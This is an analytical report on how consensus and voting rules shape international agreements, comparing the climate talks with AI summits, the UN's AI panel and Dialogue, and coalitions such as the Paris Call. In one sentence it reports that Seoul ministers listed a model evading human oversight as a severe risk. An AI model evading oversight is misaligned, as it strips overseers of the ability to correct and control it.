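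The objectors in AI talks may differ from those in climate talks. Without a veto, Saudi Arabia would have had limited means to stop a climate protocol, but an AI power could still refuse to join an agreement and continue building AI systems.

AI powers may also be easier to satisfy than oil exporters. Saudi Arabia loses sales whenever other countries burn less oil, so a stronger climate agreement usually hurts it more. The United States would lose if it restrained its own companies while China's carried on, but it might gain from a rule that restrained both. Either country could drop its objection if it could reliably check that the other was complying, although both might still prefer to race if they expected to win.

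Some objectors, like the oil exporters, would have little leverage apart from their veto. Harvard International Review mentions the fear that limits on AI development could stop poorer countries from catching up. A government with this fear might block a text that the AI powers had already accepted. The climate talks would then be a good guide to the consensus rule's effect, but outvoting that government could be unfair, because it would be objecting to a disadvantage that the others had not tried to remove.

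### Do decision rules matter at all?

A more basic objection is that decision rules reflect power and interests and have little effect of their own. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and do little to change how states behave. On this view, the climate talks have no voting rule because oil exporters and donors were strong enough to prevent one, and these states would have resisted unwelcome decisions under any rule.

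The climate record offers some support for this. The parties rarely vote, even when the rules allow it. In Doha, they didn't vote even though the majority would probably have won. And even if negotiators could have outvoted the United States, they would still have had to limit the Paris Agreement's legal obligations to get the country to join.

The best reply is to look for cases where the rule changed but power and interests did not. The Arms Trade Treaty comes close. Three states blocked the text under consensus, and five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by vote. Power and interests had changed little in that time, so the different result was almost entirely due to the rule.

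The International Atomic Energy Agency is another example. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, so the membership reflects power. But the board can vote. In February 2006 it decided by 27 votes to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, over the opposition of Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, any of which could have blocked the decision under a consensus rule.

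Rules can also outlast the circumstances that produced them. A single objector can still block a voting rule in the climate talks, even if most other parties have changed their minds since 1995.

These examples show that a decision rule can determine whether states adopt a text or refer a case. They are much weaker evidence that the rule changes how powerful states behave afterwards. The Arms Trade Treaty does not bind Russia, and the vote on Iran sent the case to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Mearsheimer's argument is therefore strongest when the others need the objector's cooperation, which in AI usually means the objector is the United States or China, and weakest when the objectors are few and the rest can manage without them.

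### Choosing a precedent

Scholars who compare AI with other fields rarely recommend copying one of them. Cihon and colleagues (including Luke Kemp, who has also studied voting in the climate talks) looked at trade, environmental and other regimes and concluded that an institution's design matters more than whether the world has one central AI body or many smaller ones. They also warned that locking in an inadequate institution could be worse than leaving AI governance fragmented.

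Researchers who compared international regimes found that it is hard for an agreement to have both many members and strict rules. They expected this trade-off to be a particular problem for AI, because the leading developers include powerful states that may be among the most opposed to global regulation.

Nuclear weapons are the most popular comparison for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from them. Critics object that AI has many civilian uses, that private companies develop it and that it is harder to detect than a nuclear programme. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even when the fields differ greatly, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a lesson, and old proposals can make governments more willing to consider ideas that would otherwise seem too radical.

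One study in her review contrasts two attempts to control nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve the United States' lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. This suggests that the interests of the United States and China will matter more to a strict AI treaty than its voting rule, and that China is unlikely to consent to a proposal that preserves an American lead.

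Harvard International Review reports that most experts who compare AI with climate change favour a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change over a treaty, although it gives no count. The UN's new scientific panel on AI already does some of the work of such a body. A panel can help governments agree on the facts, but they would still need a way to decide how to act on them.

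The Wassenaar Arrangement may be a closer precedent than the climate talks for how consensus affects the governance of a fast-moving technology. It is a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses, and its members update their control lists by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates. The United States and several allies have since introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment without waiting for the full group. They could do this because their companies make much of the equipment.

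## AI summit declarations and UN dialogues

Unlike the Wassenaar members, the host of an AI summit does not have to work around a consensus rule. It can gather signatures for a text from willing governments even if others object.

### Signing instead of not objecting

A COP decision applies to every party, including those that stood aside, whereas a sign-on declaration politically binds only its signatories. In the accident-reporting example, if the ten states decided by consensus, State J could block the reporting duty for all of them. At a summit, the states that wanted the duty would promise each other to report their accidents, and J would not sign and so would have no commitment to report.

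Hosts of AI summits have left details of the countries involved blank in draft declarations. The Paris summit's draft, in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), gave the number of participating countries as "XX". India's draft a year later ended with an empty list for the names of endorsing countries. Governments can also join a declaration after the summit, as New Zealand did almost a year after the first one.

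A host still has a reason to weaken the text. In the five-state example with a default of 0, consensus limited the text to 2. A host collecting signatures could propose a text at 8 and go without the least ambitious state, or propose one at 2 and get all five. The weaker text is tempting if the least ambitious state's companies build most of the technology. A state whose signature matters less to the host has little to bargain with, because it no longer has a veto.

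### Four summits

| Text | Countries | US | China | UK | Wording on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Seoul Declaration by leaders, May 2024 | 10 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Developers of frontier AI have a "particular responsibility" |
| Seoul statement by ministers, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Plans to identify the level at which risks become severe |
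| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 at first | No | Yes | No | AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recognises the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures" |

The UK held the first summit at Bletchley Park and focused it mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The participants agreed to study the risks and develop policies suited to their own circumstances, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They set no limits on AI development. The UK discussed safety testing in a smaller meeting with AI companies, the EU and ten countries, without China, and published the result as a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023).

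Six months later, the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The next day, ministers from a larger group issued the more detailed *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). They said a model could pose severe risks by helping people make chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. They also planned to work on thresholds for severe risk, with the "ambition" of having proposals to consider before the Paris summit. China did not sign and does not appear to have explained why.

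At the Paris summit, France and India wanted to discuss access to AI, jobs and energy as well as safety. More than 100 countries took part, according to the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), but The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that only 58 signed. Britain and the United States did not. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about national security. The United States did not explain its decision in detail, but Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

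Both countries rejoined the endorsers in New Delhi. The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of its endorsers, is mostly about making AI more widely available. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk". Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that critics thought the declaration too generic to protect the public.

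Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If it cannot have both, it will have to choose between keeping New Delhi's broad membership and returning to Seoul's more specific safety language.

### Did more signatures mean weaker wording?

At first sight, wording at the four summits seems to get weaker as more governments sign. From fewest countries to most, using the ministers' statement for Seoul, the order is Seoul, Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Ranking the summits from the most specific safety wording to the least arguably gives the same order. If the number of countries were unrelated to the wording, the two rankings would match exactly only one time in 24.

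That calculation overstates the evidence. Seoul had only one country fewer than Bletchley, so the order of those two means little. If either could come first, the chance of a match rises to one in 12. The summits' dates explain the pattern almost as well as their size does. By 2025 the hosts had shifted their focus from safety to access and investment, and the United States had a new government hostile to international AI rules.

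The leaders' declaration in Seoul also contradicts the claim. Only ten countries and the EU issued it, but its wording on severe risks is vaguer than in the statement by the 27 countries whose ministers met the next day. The Paris statement also fits the claim poorly, because its safety wording was weak even though neither the United States nor the UK signed it. One of the UK's complaints was that the text did too little on security, so a stronger text might have appealed more to the UK, though not necessarily to the United States.

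The four finished texts cannot show which governments asked for changes or would have signed something stronger. Earlier drafts might, but the available ones date from too late in the negotiations. The Paris draft of 7 February 2025 has the same safety passage as the final statement. The Indian draft of 10 February 2026, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the declaration published 11 days later. That draft was already a revised version, so any important concessions probably came earlier.

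Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration appeared on a Saturday night, a day later than most people had expected. The wording had hardly changed, so India may have spent the extra day collecting signatures.

### Creating the UN panel and Dialogue

The UN's bargaining over AI is better documented. In the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, UN members promised to create a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. Spain and Costa Rica then led talks on the details. Their June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), differs in several ways from the 17 July draft of the same title and from the final resolution.

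| Subject | June draft | July draft | Final resolution, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text on priorities for AI governance | A chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact | Negotiations on a declaration | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |
| Experts' conflicts of interest | Encourages candidates to disclose them | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure |
| Limit on similar experts | None | Two with the same affiliation | Two with the same nationality or affiliation |
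| Future of the panel and Dialogue | The Assembly must review them | The Assembly may decide whether to continue them | The Assembly may decide whether to continue them |

The plan for a declaration lasted only a few weeks. The change from negotiations to consultations weakened the commitment, as the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" did in the Geneva weapons talks. But the rules on conflicts of interest became stricter, so the states did not simply remove everything that anyone disliked. The drafts do not show who wanted each change.

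The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. Under the resolution, the panel's 40 experts serve for three years and write a yearly report on existing research. The report should be useful to governments without prescribing policy. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI.

Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but would keep insisting on help for developing countries. The EU welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN was still relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

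### The vote on the panel's members

The consensus lasted less than six months, until the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 experts the Secretary-General had recommended. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members did not vote.

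The United States called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because Russia had nominated an expert who, Ukraine said, had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. America's European allies voted in favour, according to Newsday.

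If the Assembly had needed consensus, the United States could have blocked the appointments or demanded a different panel. Instead, the Assembly held a vote, which the United States lost by 115 votes. The panel can still do most of its work despite US opposition, because its experts mainly assess published research. They would need more help from the US government if they wanted American companies to hand over unpublished test results.

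The appointments left open how the experts would make decisions. The UK asked them to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure. Governments do not have to approve the experts' reports, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN's climate science panel line by line. A state therefore cannot insist on softer wording, but it may find the conclusions easier to dismiss because it has never accepted them.

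### What the first Dialogue produced

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 60 ministers and 1,000 other organisations. The scientific panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities (IT-Online, 2026).

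The governments did not negotiate a joint text. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary two months later. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies, lists four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI can help development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build the skills to use it.
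- Unequal access to computing power, data and expertise needs more investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments should consider human rights, and especially children's safety, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work together.

Few governments would object to any of these. The summary may also make the states sound closer than they were. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the official statements and finds no reference to human rights in those of Türkiye, Japan, or the G77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in international human rights law. The omissions do not necessarily show opposition, and all of these governments had accepted a reference to human rights in the 2025 resolution. Still, negotiators would probably have had to argue over what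 the third point required.

EJIL: Talk! considers the Dialogue most likely to produce real commitments on access to AI. It found that speakers said little about which forum should prevent AI from endangering peace and security.

### A chair's summary or a negotiated text

A chair's summary lets a meeting end with a document even if the participants disagree. Suppose the ten states in the accident-reporting example discuss the issue instead of voting on a motion. The chair can write that most of them support reporting within thirty days and that one, State J, opposes it. State J has nothing to block, and the other states do not have to weaken their position to get J to accept it.

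The G20 used this method in February 2023, when Russia and China would not accept two paragraphs about the war in Ukraine. India, which chaired the finance ministers' meeting, issued a chair's summary that included the paragraphs and named the two countries that disagreed. This preserved the rest of the ministers' work and let outsiders see who had objected to what. In Antalya, a similar summary would have recorded the support for a transition away from fossil fuels, but it would not have committed anyone to anything new.

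The drawback of a chair's summary is that no government has agreed to it, so a minister can ignore it without breaking a promise. A diplomat who quotes it at the next meeting may be told that it was only the chairs' opinion. A summary also leaves out the bargaining through which governments learn what trades the others would accept. The chairs have more power over its wording than a COP president, who needs the parties to agree to a text.

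The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, should go further. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to reach common understandings on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. The resolution does not specify what the co-chairs should do if one state refuses to agree. Before the consultations begin, they should tell governments whether they would record the disagreement or remove the disputed point.

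The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. The centre's later *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes organising the consultations around the scientific panel's work. That could help governments agree on which risks are serious, though the United States objected to the UN's role rather than to a particular finding.

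### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, speaking in Barbados at the end of a special summit on AI safety, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

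Guterres cannot make governments do this, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. The UN's recent record suggests that a year is a short time for such work. After promising the panel and the Dialogue, governments took 11 months to agree on the terms for both, almost 17 months to appoint the panel's experts and more than 21 months to hold the first Dialogue.

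| Procedure | Who could block it | Ready by November 2027? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common understandings from the second Dialogue | Possibly any state, depending on how the co-chairs handle objections | Yes | None |
| General Assembly resolution | Enough states to deny it a majority, or two-thirds on an important question | Yes | None for rules on AI |
| Security Council resolution | Any of the five permanent members, or seven of the 15 members by withholding their votes | Only if the main powers agree | Can bind every UN member |
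| New treaty | Depends on the conference's rules | Unlikely | Binds states that ratify it, once in force |

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI in September. The landmine ban shows that a treaty can be negotiated quickly, since its supporters finished the text 11 months after Canada's invitation. But they already agreed on the main rule and were willing to go ahead without the United States. Supporters of an AI treaty have not yet agreed on what it should prohibit.

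The Security Council can act quickly. In 2004 it ordered every country to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could try a similar order for AI models that help people make such weapons, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto it. Countries outside the Council might also resent rules they had no part in writing. Pakistan, for example, supports slowing the development of frontier AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

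A General Assembly resolution is therefore the most realistic way to meet the deadline. It could recommend common safety tests and a format for accident reports, and a majority could adopt it over American objections. The independent oversight would be harder to deliver. The Assembly could set up a group of inspectors, but it could not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to let them examine a model. The American government would have to require access, or the companies would have to grant it voluntarily.

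### Do declarations lead to law or replace it?

Defenders of non-binding declarations argue that governments need to agree on terms and get used to working together before they accept legal duties. One good precedent is a voluntary system that two UN agencies set up in 1989, under which countries could refuse imports of certain dangerous chemicals. Nine years later, governments turned it into a binding treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. By then they had seen how the system worked, so the treaty involved fewer unknowns.

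There is some evidence that voluntary commitments can also influence law in AI. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the summit, so Seoul was not the only influence. Still, lawmakers could look at existing frameworks and require something similar from companies that had not volunteered.

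Critics reply that a declaration can take the place of a law by letting governments look active. The best precedent is forests. Governments at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit could not agree to negotiate a forest treaty, so they adopted non-binding principles instead, and more than 30 years later there is still no global forest treaty. The principles made it easier for governments to leave Rio without a treaty, but they may not be the reason there is still none, since the countries that opposed one in 1992 might have kept opposing it anyway.

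Critics have a more recent example from American AI policy. In September 2026, President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). An administration that wants to avoid new laws can point to such an agreement as an alternative.

The record of past summit promises supports both sides. Governments met again in 2024, as they had said at Bletchley they would. The international scientific report on AI safety came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit, as ministers in Seoul had wanted, and several countries' AI safety institutes formed a network. These promises mostly required research and meetings, which a government can support without restricting its companies.

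Governments did much less about the thresholds for severe risk. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. Some officials may have continued the work elsewhere, but the signatories did not have to explain the omission, because the Seoul statement had no procedure for checking progress and the next host could choose other priorities.

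Most of the 16 companies published a framework by the Paris summit, some only days before, but others missed the deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model without promptly publishing enough safety information. Google said it had kept its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

A declaration is more likely to lead to law if it contains a specific promise that outsiders can check and legislators can copy. The companies at the Seoul summit made such a promise when they agreed to publish a framework by a certain date. The New Delhi Declaration has many more signatories, but its safety wording contains little that a parliament could turn into law.

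## Universal membership or small coalitions

The New Delhi Declaration has many endorsers and vague safety wording, which fits an old argument that international agreements rarely have both many members and strict rules. If the argument is right, governments that want strict AI rules should begin with a few willing states.

### The argument that breadth costs depth

The argument has three steps:

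1. More members bring more varied interests.
2. Consensus gives the most leverage to the member least willing to act.
3. A broad agreement therefore asks little of anyone.

Under consensus, extra members matter only if they widen the range of views, so a group's makeup can matter more than its size. In the five-state example with a default of 0, the least willing state, which prefers a level of 1, keeps any agreement at 2 or below. Adding a hundred states that prefer 5 would not change that limit, but removing the least willing state would raise it to 8.

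*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1998) is the best-known statement of the argument. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) illustrates it with eleven states, ranked from the most to the least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven join and choose a single level by majority vote, they settle on the level the sixth state prefers. If only the five most willing join, they settle on the level the third state prefers, and the members cut more. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore recommended starting small and admitting other states as they become more willing.

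The trade-off also appears in this version, where the states vote. Replacing consensus with majority rule would remove the least willing state's veto, but reluctant members would still lower the common level.

Scott Barrett, whose classification of global problems appears above, reached a similar result by studying free-riding, or benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing. In a 1994 paper, he looked for treaties that no member would gain by leaving. He found that where cooperation would bring the largest gains, such a treaty would have few members or achieve little.

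Barrett later showed that a broad, shallow treaty can still be a better choice than an ambitious one among a few states when the outcome depends on total effort. For example, if ten states each cut pollution by 2 units, they remove 20 units, while three states that each cut 6 remove only 18.

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor thought countries' interests were too varied for a single comprehensive climate treaty, and that a loose set of institutions could adapt more easily. Cihon and colleagues describe a similar proposal for military AI, in which governments would negotiate separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could join at least some of them.

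### Different duties for different states

Gilligan accepts that the trade-off exists when every member has to follow the same policy. He argues that it disappears when members can take on different commitments, as they did under the Kyoto Protocol.

He tests this with a bargaining model of five states. Each wants the others to emit nothing, but four want to emit 1 unit themselves and the fifth wants to emit 2. One state proposes a treaty that sets a separate limit for each member.

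| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty among all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of three other states | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Leaving out the fifth, most reluctant state raises total pollution by more than half. That state's cuts benefit everyone, so when it is included, the proposer can ask the others for deeper cuts and they will still accept. But the resulting treaty is unequal, because the reluctant state cuts by a third and three of the others by almost 90 per cent.

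The model leaves out free riding, the hardest part of the problem. The fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that the treaty fails if any invited state refuses, a limitation he acknowledges. Real treaties usually enter into force without some of the states that negotiators wanted.

Evidence from trade suggests that broad membership can also weaken an agreement over time. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce and Eldredge found that the world trade system increased trade between its members less as more countries joined. They studied the World Trade Organization and its predecessor partly because both work by consensus. But tariffs had already fallen a long way by the time many later members joined, so there was less left to gain.

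### Paris as a test

The Paris Agreement tests Gilligan's idea because each party sets its own target. The agreement has achieved breadth, since almost every country joined, but less depth. Its goal is to keep warming well below 2°C. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries fully met their targets, and by 2.8°C under existing policies.

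When the parties adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, projections were for 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Projected warming has since fallen, but nobody can say how much of this is due to the treaty, because solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper.

In Gilligan's model, states bargain over each other's limits and punish members that cheat, but the parties to Paris do neither. Paris therefore shows that flexible duties can get states to join, but not whether flexible duties combined with bargaining and enforcement would also produce deep cuts.

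An AI treaty could come closer to the model by setting different duties for different countries and making those duties conditional on each other. For example, countries whose companies train frontier models could accept outside testing, while the rest promised to report accidents and prosecute misuse.

### Does a veto keep states in?

Defenders of consensus argue that greater participation and compliance make up for less decisiveness. A government may join a body more readily if nobody can outvote it, and may be more willing to carry out a decision it could have blocked.

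A veto plausibly makes states that fear being outvoted more willing to join an agreement. The United States and other donors insisted on a veto over climate finance in the 1990s, and they might have contributed less without one. But a veto isn't always necessary for wide membership. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, allows some decisions by vote, and every UN member has joined it.

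High compliance is weak evidence that a treaty changed what states did. All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period met their targets, though nine had to buy emission credits from abroad. Eastern European countries met theirs easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and left the protocol. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway.

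The United States, now the most important case, left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). It remains a party to the climate convention until its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. Naharnet's *Democrats attend UN climate talks* (2026) describes it as having already pulled out of the entire process, which fairly describes its diplomacy but not its legal position.

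The American government could therefore still have objected to a COP decision in Antalya, but it sent no official delegation, as ABC News' *What to know about COP31* (2026) reported. State and local officials attended as observers.

The US withdrawal shows that a veto cannot keep a government in a process whose purpose it rejects. American negotiators had never been outvoted at a COP and had obtained the wording they needed in Paris, but the concessions other countries made to them lasted longer than US participation. Consensus may still have helped, because the United States stayed in the convention for more than three decades and might have left sooner under a voting rule.

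The UN Environment Programme expected the US exit from the Paris Agreement to cancel about 0.1°C of the recent improvement in projected warming. But other large emitters have kept negotiating. China, the EU and Canada hosted a climate meeting in Brussels in June 2026, where China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said some countries' absence would not slow the process, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

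The absence of American negotiators did not save the Antalya pact either. When several states are prepared to block a text, the absence of one makes little difference.

### What climate coalitions have done

Governments frustrated by the consensus rule have begun to act in smaller groups. At COP30 more than 80 countries supported a roadmap for transitioning away from fossil fuels, but the parties could not agree to include one in the main decision. The COP30 president, André Corrêa do Lago, promised to produce one on his own authority. Carbon Brief describes growing coalitions in favour of such roadmaps at COP31.

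Colombia and the Netherlands also called a conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, for governments that wanted to discuss ending their reliance on fossil fuels. They scheduled it for April 2026, between the two COPs. Such a meeting cannot change the convention's decisions or direct its funds, but no oil exporter can veto its conclusions. Goodfellow presents it as one way around the deadlock. He also quotes Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, telling COP31 that a lack of consensus "must not become an obstacle to progress".

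The electrification pledge in Antalya allows a rare comparison between the two methods, because its 80 or so signatories backed the same 35 per cent goal that appeared in the rejected pact. Working outside the negotiations saved the goal but did not make it more ambitious. The goal also applies to the world as a whole, so it does not specify how much each signatory should do.

A small coalition can therefore still make only weak commitments. Leaving out the least willing states means the rest could agree to more, but they still have to want to. The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, an earlier group led by the United States, had the same weakness. It had no penalties and closed in 2011, although Cihon and colleagues report the view that it helped by obtaining voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

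### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to make a small group both demanding and attractive to join. Member countries would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club.

The tariff is meant to discourage free-riding. Suppose a country would spend $10 billion a year to meet the club's carbon price and would gain $2 billion from its own cuts. It benefits from the members' cuts whether or not it joins, so joining costs it a net $8 billion. If the club's tariff would cost it $9 billion, it is better off joining. The pressure to join increases as the club grows, because each new member adds another market where outsiders pay the tariff.

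Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions. Without a penalty, no coalition that did much to cut emissions was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in every region, and at $50 the tariff needed was around 5 per cent. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff, the highest he tried, could not hold a broad club together. The penalty therefore allowed much wider membership and much deeper emissions cuts, although the model still showed a trade-off between the two.

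The main weakness is the assumption that outsiders would not retaliate. A large economy might respond with its own tariffs, and a uniform tariff would probably break existing trade law. The G7 launched a Climate Club in 2022, but it is a forum for cooperation on cleaner industry and imposes no penalty on outsiders. The EU's carbon border levy does impose a cost, but only on certain goods and according to the emissions from making them.

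An AI club could penalize non-members by restricting their access to chips, cloud computing or customers instead of imposing a general tariff. This penalty might be severe, since a developer without advanced chips cannot easily train a frontier model. But the United States controls much of that access, so a club without the United States would have a weaker penalty and would face the country best able to retaliate. The Netherlands and Japan have some leverage because they make machines that advanced chip factories need, but both depend on the United States for their security.

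### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a discussion that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

The lists of signatories differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the list was still open and being updated, which probably accounts for the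 three extra states.

The wording also differs slightly. Both versions call for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the Dutch one includes verification. If the Dutch text is later, the declaration became a little stronger as it gained members.

The signatories promise to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish all but the sensitive results in a standard format. Developers commit to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also want faster alerts about serious incidents, but have so far agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

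Many of the promises are qualified. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to decide when testing is appropriate. The French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

A larger group had made stronger demands seven weeks earlier. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc,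 2026). All of the Paris Call's first six states except France had supported the earlier call.

This seems to contradict the breadth-depth argument, since more states backed the stronger text. The likely reason is that most of the 20 governments have no frontier developer at home, so mandatory testing would mainly burden companies elsewhere. In Paris, by contrast, some of the companies that would have to submit to testing were signing the text themselves. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence of depth when they are asking others to act.

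### Other small groups on AI

Three other groups or channels matter for frontier AI.

| Group | Members | Notable absentees | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety and security institutes, launched in 2024 | At its launch, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | China | Joint research and comparable tests |
| G7 Hiroshima process, begun in 2023 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU | China and India | A voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
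| US-China talks | The two governments | All others | A 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The institutes' network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members do technical work, comparing how they test models, because the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on the method. The Paris Call's signatories want to use the network to make results comparable across regions. The network cannot order a company to hand over a model or stop a release.

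The G7 process puts the United States in the same group as its main allies. Its code asks developers to test their models, report incidents and protect model weights, and companies can describe through the OECD how they follow it. About 50 countries, including G7 members, support the process through a "friends group". Those outside the G7 had no part in writing the original code, which shows how a few states can set terms that others later endorse. The terms were easy to endorse because they required little of governments.

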